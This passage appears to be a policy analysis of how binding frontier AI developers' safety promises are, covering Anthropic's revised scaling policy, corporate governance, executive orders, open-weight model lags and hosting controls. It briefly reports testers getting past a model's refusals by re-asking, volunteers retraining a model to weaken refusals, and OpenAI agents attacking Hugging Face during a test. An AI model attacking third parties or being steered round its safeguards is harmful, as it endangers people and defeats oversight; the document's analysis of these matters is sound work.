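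New guidelines would help more companies, including any that wanted to join later. They would not bind the courts either, though judges might find them persuasive, according to Mondaq. In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance but no exemption, and one warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave companies more room to coordinate than the dispute about a waiver suggests.

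A court ruling would carry more weight, but the subscribers' case may not produce a useful one. If the judge finds that the companies never made an agreement, the case will end without a ruling on whether such an agreement would be legal.

Congress could exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. Companies A and B could then slow down together, but company C could still refuse. Congress could instead require all three to slow down. Felstead thinks such a requirement would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

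Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay, on 30 November, he outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

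## Do promises outlast a change of strategy, owner or government?

A promise that suits a company or a government when it is made may no longer suit it when the time comes to keep it. Economists call this time inconsistency. In Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 example, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway.

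An AI developer can have the same problem. Suppose it promises to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous to secure. It estimates a 10% chance that it will have to stop, which would cost $4 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $400 million. If the promise attracts $500 million of business from cautious customers, it is worth making. But if a model becomes that dangerous, the company already has the customers, and stopping costs the full $4 billion. It then has a financial reason to keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than that in lost business, departing staff, damages or fines.

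A company may also change its mind for better reasons, such as learning that a precaution doesn't work. So it matters who has to agree to a change, and what the company loses by making it.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a leading developer, in September 2023. It required higher levels of safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

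The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, and in a note in the 2024 version Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Few outsiders read the promise as having such exceptions. The employee who led the later rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

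Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and of these Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
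|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their risk reduction |
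| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets that test and whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough. It promises to delay only when it has time to spare or when its rivals are equally careful. Neither promise applies if a serious competitor is close behind and careless.

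Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but slower studies did not settle how much they would help an attacker. Politics in Washington had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of protection alone. RAND researchers described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but this would have defeated their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

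The first reason is new information about how well anyone can measure danger. The other two concern the cost of keeping the promise, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict. Anthropic said it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that this might not be possible at higher levels. It dropped the costlier commitments before they fell due and kept the rest. A smaller precedent came in May 2025, when Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from a security standard in the same month that it first activated the safeguards at that level. The company said the relevant threats did not require such protection. It may have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

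In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believed the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. An Anthropic executive had already said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

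Version 3.0 took effect on the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. This was probably a coincidence, since the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it is more accurate to say it revised the promise than breached it. But that right also meant the promise did little to bind the company. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust, without needing anyone outside Anthropic to agree. The company had published four further versions by July 2026.

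California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, may not have helped either, because Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document. A developer can therefore try to put its most ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, although the state could still act against false statements in either.

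Anthropic's later conduct was better than its critics feared. The founders wrote in its share prospectus that the company had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026). This is the founders' own account in a document meant to sell shares, but the company did restrict the model, apparently without needing the old promise to make it do so.

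Amodei made a new promise on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stronger than the written policy because he made no exception for careless competitors, but Anthropic can drop it at least as easily as it dropped the first promise.

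### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other developers had already reserved the right to relax their safeguards. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

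Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's commitments could also depend on others, because its 2025 framework defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model might not cross that threshold if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to monitor because the company has to announce when it is using the clause. Anthropic instead requires both its board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

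A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them is more honest than a promise the developer expects to break. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower everyone's safeguards. If developer C releases a dangerous model without protection, A can relax its safeguards in response, and B can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. Anthropic feared that careless developers would set the pace if it paused alone, and these clauses could let them set the level of protection too.

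### Who can enforce a company's stated purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Gadinis, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026 that directors of ordinary corporations must focus only on shareholders' wealth. Public benefit status therefore gives directors a defence if shareholders sue them over an expensive delay.

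Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance shareholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, so a charity worried about safety could buy enough to sue. But it would probably lose, because courts accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person could have approved it. A company can also give up its public benefit status if its board and a majority of its voting shares agree, unless its charter requires more.

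Anthropic added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees control a special share that lets them elect and remove directors but gives them no financial stake in how the company performs. Anthropic says the trust can choose a majority of the board, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that it elects three of the seven directors directly. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

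If the trustees thought Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could not stop the release or dismiss him themselves. They could replace the three directors they choose, but would need a fourth vote to win on the board. The seventh director or one chosen by the founders might well share their concern and provide that vote, but the trust couldn't be sure of a majority if the founders were determined to oppose it.

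It is also unclear who could make the trustees act. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company and its large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, but customers and public officials had no comparable right. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

A company's board can normally change the powers of its own safety committee or dissolve it. Anthropic's board has such a committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's committee is harder to remove because the company promised California that it would keep the committee, and the state's attorney general can go to court over that promise.

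### What a listing or a merger changes

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, and its market value reached about $2 trillion on the first day. If news of a delayed model cut the share price by 5%, investors would lose about $100 billion on paper. But they could not vote the board out, because the founders and the trust together control board elections. Employees who own shares might put more pressure on the company than outside investors could.

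Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Like the prospectus's other risk warnings, this one makes it safer for directors to keep a promise but doesn't penalize them for breaking one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

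xAI's corporate protections disappeared before any listing. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, the month in which it signed the Seoul commitments, but the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early 2026 and raised $75 billion in its own listing that June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, Gadinis notes, SpaceX presented the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot as giving users "greater flexibility and control".

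No public record shows SpaceX renouncing xAI's pledges, and Musk signed the Accord for xAI months after the merger. But he controlled both companies, so the case is weak evidence of how a new owner with different views would behave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have little chance of making him keep or drop the pledges.

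The effect of a merger depends on the kind of promise:

- A contract normally survives. The merged company takes it over, or the old company remains a party to it as a subsidiary.
- A statute still applies, and may even apply more strictly. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so SpaceX's sales help to put xAI above the $500 million threshold.
- A pledge survives only if the new owner chooses to honour it.

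A buyer can avoid even a contractual commitment by taking a company's staff and technology without buying the company itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, and paid to license its models. Inflection still existed and its pledges still stood. Little changed because Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but a buyer that had signed nothing could have gained the same staff and technology without being bound by Inflection's pledges.

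### What survived the revocation of Biden's order

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. Trump could revoke it without anyone's consent and without owing compensation, and when he did, companies no longer had to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

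The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports routine, but had not finished it. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency must normally publish its plan to repeal a rule, consider public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court.

The 2023 company pledges were not part of the order, so they did not legally end with it. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed a page about the pledges from its website. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would make that clearer. But the new White House had little interest in promises made to Biden, so a company that let them lapse risked less than before.

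Other parts of Biden's policy lasted because someone else still wanted them. The government's AI testing institute kept working with developers under a new name, since both sides found the tests useful. California's legislature used the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order in SB 53. Trump's order of June 2026 is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and his successor will have no obligation to the Accord's signatories.

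The two kinds of reversal also reinforce each other. Anthropic cited the US government's turn away from regulation as a reason for weakening its own policy. When a government drops its rules, it becomes harder for a careful company to keep a promise, because its competitors no longer face the same duty.

### Why a legislature cannot bind the next one

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it takes another act of Congress. But no Congress can make an ordinary law permanent. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of its successors. Otherwise, voters could elect new legislators who had no power to change existing laws.

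This limits what Congress can offer developers. Suppose it passes a law that requires outside audits and, in exchange, stops states from regulating frontier models for ten years. Two years later, a new Congress could keep the audits but let states regulate again, and the companies would have no legal claim merely because the law had changed.

Marshall also recognised an exception for rights that people had already acquired under a contract. The Constitution restricts the states' power to impair contracts but has no such clause for Congress. The federal government can still owe damages when it makes a contract and then changes the law.

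### When the government has to pay for changing the law

The leading case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), came out of the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. So many savings banks were failing that the government could not afford to pay all their depositors, so regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones. They let the buyers count the failing banks' shortfall as an asset called goodwill.

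For example, a bank might take over another that owed $100 million more than it owned. Regulators would let the buyer count that $100 million toward the capital it had to hold, and write it off over 35 years. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. Banks that had met the capital rules suddenly fell short, and regulators seized some of them.

Three of the banks sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, seven to two. Congress could change the rules, but the government had promised these banks particular treatment and had to pay damages for withdrawing it. Justice David Souter's lead opinion treated the promise as a kind of insurance, under which the government kept its power to legislate but agreed to bear the loss if it used that power.

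An AI developer could try to get similar protection. It might agree to give a federal institute early access to its models for five years. In return, the government might promise to accept the institute's tests in place of another federal review and to pay the developer's extra costs if the law changed. If Congress then required the other review, the developer would have to comply but could claim those costs. With that assurance, the developer might accept stricter duties from the start.

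The protection has several limits:

- As with any contract, the official who signs must have authority to make the promise.
- The government is generally not liable when a law that applies to everyone happens to make its contracts harder to perform. The contract should therefore say clearly who bears the risk of a new law.
- Federal purchase contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience, after which the supplier can recover some costs but not the profits it expected.
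- Winning can take years. Glendale, one of the three banks, was first awarded about $909 million, but ended up with about $381 million, more than a decade after Congress changed the law.

*Winstar* also protects only the party that made a contract with the government. If officials promised a developer to test every model and then stopped testing, the developer might have a claim, but the people the tests were meant to protect would not.

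### What it costs to go back on a promise

| Promise | Who can undo it | Main cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge or published safety policy | The company | Reputation, and perhaps some staff and customers |
| Public benefit status | The board and a majority of voting shares | A shareholder vote |
| Anthropic's trust | A large enough majority of shareholders, on the 2023 terms | An open fight over control |
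| OpenAI's agreement with California | Only both parties together | A lawsuit if OpenAI acts alone |
| Executive order | The president | Almost nothing |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Months of work and enough votes |
| Federal contract that covers changes in the law | The government | Damages |

Pledges, published policies and executive orders are mostly statements of intent, because whoever made them can withdraw them alone. Public benefit status is little more binding, since it permits caution without requiring it. Anthropic's trust makes a reversal harder, but mainly when the trustees and the founders disagree, and the founders have more power. Contracts and statutes make it hardest, because someone other than the party that wants to change course has to consent or can penalize that party. Even these depend on officials willing to use them. A future attorney general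 of California could agree to end the state's deal with OpenAI, or never enforce it.

A developer could make a promise to pause more believable by signing a contract under which any weakening of its safety policy needed a public body's consent or took effect only after a year's notice. The notice period would be useful even without the consent requirement, because a company under pressure to release a particular model could not weaken the policy in time for that release.

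## How much lies beyond the companies that have signed?

A promise covers only the developer that made it, even if that developer can't take it back. How much the promise protects the public depends on how soon someone else can offer the same capability. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and most of those open models came from companies that had not signed the Accord.

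### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 they had estimated a lag of three months.

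Epoch AI uses a lenient test for catching up. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's actual score had to be higher than the older model's, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

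Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and reported the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

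AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested few such networks, and a model might stall because of poor planning rather than poor hacking. The networks also had no active defenders. But the researchers didn't tune the open models for the tests, so a determined attacker might get better results from them. Safeguards made little difference. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the researchers got past the refusals by asking again.

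Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, The Decoder reported. The gap looked smaller in November, when the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane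 de top*. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

### What the open-weight developers have signed

| Developer | Open-weight models | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi | No | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Yes | No |
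| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | No | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen | No | No |
| Mistral | Mistral | Yes | No |
| Meta | Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemma | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes | Yes |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also joined the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. Signing a commitment is a poor guide to what these companies do. Z.ai missed its Seoul deadline for a safety framework, yet it later delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

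American signatories have also published weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6.

Laws with numerical thresholds may miss the same developers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold. Its estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 are lower. The V4-Pro estimate is too uncertain to show whether the model falls below the EU threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But a computing threshold meant to identify the most dangerous models works less well once developers can get close to the frontier with much less computing power. The White House's voluntary testing framework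 so far doesn't cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How much time a pledge buys

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the signatories all have models that can break into a typical hospital's network, and they keep their promise not to release them. If the lag stays at four to seven months, someone else will publish the weights of a comparable model between 1 May and 1 August. The public, including criminals, would then get this ability four to seven months later than if the signatories had released their models.

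The time gained is the lag or the time the signatories hold back, whichever is shorter. If they release their models after three months, the gain is three months. If they wait a year, the gain is still only four to seven months, and for the rest of the year they are withholding something that people can download elsewhere.

A government can't use all of that time. If officials learn of the ability after one month and defenders need another two to find the flaws it could exploit, hospitals have one to four months left to install the fixes.

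The lag may not stay constant, and AISI's estimates of it have fallen since 2025. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match them. Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag, since competitors couldn't train on its answers. The calculation also assumes that the signatories would otherwise have released the ability without effective safeguards. If their safeguards would have stopped most criminals, the pledge achieved less.

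### What a government could do with the time

With early access to Mythos Preview, a well-staffed organisation can fix security bugs much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026 after getting access, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Volunteer projects can't move as fast. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them by 22 May, but only 75 had been fixed. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes quickly enough. More early access would not help them much. A government could pay people to write and check the fixes, and require hospitals and utilities to install them by a set date.

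Fixes also have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so an open-weight model can make a delay in updating users dangerous.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. If so, governments should prepare for open access. A few months' delay still helps them prepare, though it helps little if nobody uses the time to make repairs.

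### Training on scattered machines

Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and ordinary internet connections are too slow. Decentralised training reduces how often they communicate. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, it works like this:

1. Each participant receives a copy of the model and a share of the training data.
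2. Each trains its copy alone for perhaps 500 steps.
3. Each sends the others only the overall change in its copy's weights.
4. The group averages the changes, and everyone starts the next round from the same updated model.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (fragments of text). The training ran on up to 14 machines at a time, across three continents. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI described training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The group called this the largest run of its kind, and anyone with suitable hardware could join.

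A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token. The table uses this rule for the two decentralised runs and Epoch AI's estimates for the others. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Training operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | One-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Same |
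| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 20 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |

A network of volunteers is therefore very unlikely to produce a frontier model soon. It could more easily improve a model that a company has already published. Prime Intellect did this in 2025, using contributors' machines to retrain an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Much of that work was generating and checking answers, which machines can do separately.

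These projects are also less anonymous than they sound. INTELLECT-1 ran on machines with eight data-centre chips each, not on home computers, and Prime Intellect is a company that a government could make an agreement with. The company could promise to exclude certain kinds of training from its network, but not from a run that anyone may join and somebody else coordinates.

### What cloud providers can see

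A cloud provider knows who pays, which chips they rent and for how long. It usually doesn't know what they are computing, because customers expect privacy and may encrypt their data. But a very large training run is hard to hide from the provider because it uses so many chips for so long. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about three months.

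By contrast, the volunteers in the earlier European example used only 3 × 10^21 operations to retrain a published model and weaken its refusals. Eight of the same chips could do that in 11 days, for about $4,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The job would look to a cloud provider much like any small company's work.

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers verify large customers, keep records of their use and help governments enforce rules. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have made American providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Biden administration left office without finishing it.

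Such a rule would apply to developers that never signed a pledge, as long as they rented chips from a provider it covered. It would not cover companies that own their data centres, as several of the largest developers do, or Chinese laboratories that use Chinese providers. A customer could also divide its work among several providers. Someone who only wants to run a downloaded model may not need a cloud provider.

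### What hosting sites can refuse

A hosting site can see who uploads a model, how often people download it and which data they download. It can remove a model, close an account or make users request access. In 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board, and then blocked downloads. By then, people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

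A ban on one site can also lead users to move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitated real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban bound uploaders who had not agreed to it, but only on Civitai.

Those models were fairly easy to recognise because their descriptions often named the person they imitated. A model that is good at hacking may look like any other programming model until somebody tests it. Hugging Face has more than three million models and can't test them all thoroughly. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At ten runs per model, or about $460, testing every model on Hugging Face would cost about $1.4 billion, but testing the 500 most popular would cost $230,000. Staff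 would add to the cost, and many models are too small to need such a test, but a host could afford to check the models that matter most.

Hugging Face would have to check models before anyone could download them. Chinese developers can also publish on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, and Mistral released its first model through a file-sharing network with no central host. If Hugging Face refused a model, a hobbyist might never come across it, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could download it from any working link.

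### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The site would then belong to a company that has signed the Accord and whose chief executive has a close relationship with the president. Officials who wanted rules for hosting models would have an obvious company to negotiate with, and they would have leverage because Nvidia needs export licences to sell some of its chips abroad.

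The Accord's four layers don't mention hosting, so Nvidia has made no promise in it about what Hugging Face will refuse to host. Nvidia has instead promised that the site will remain open and support open models "from every model builder". Huang and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also signed a letter urging the government to support open models instead of restricting them, according to Fortune (2026).

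Nvidia has a commercial reason for this position because people who download models often buy or rent its chips to run them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that the purchase would also let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular and what data developers use. Nvidia could use that information to warn a government about a dangerous model that was spreading quickly, but also to gain an advantage over its competitors.

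The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A safety rule could raise the same concern if Nvidia alone decided which models were too dangerous to host. Published criteria and an outside tester would make such a rule easier to defend.

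### A few dangerous developers, or many followers?

Some people think agreements with a handful of companies cover most of the danger. New abilities usually appear first in those companies' laboratories, and so do some of the accidents. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no rule for open-weight models would have prevented that. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks.

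Others think this advantage disappears too quickly to rely on. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it compared on a test of that skill. Z.ai ran the test itself, which is a reason for caution. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A model that trails the best ones can still be good enough to attack a target that hasn't installed its updates.

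The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Agreements with the leading companies cover most of the risk that a developer will lose control of a new model in its own laboratory. They cover much less of the risk that criminals will misuse abilities that several developers' models already have.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement about misuse. Testers could record when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview on private tests of working attacks. If that took a year or more, open-weight models would lag further behind on the most dangerous abilities than they do on average, and pledges by the leading developers would be worth more. Investigators could also record which model an attacker used, whether its weights were public and whether a weaker model would have been enough.

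It would also help to know how long hospitals, banks and utilities take to install a critical security patch. A lag of four to seven months gives them time to prepare if most need two months, but if most need a year, open-weight models will reach attackers before the patches are in place, even if every signatory keeps its promise.
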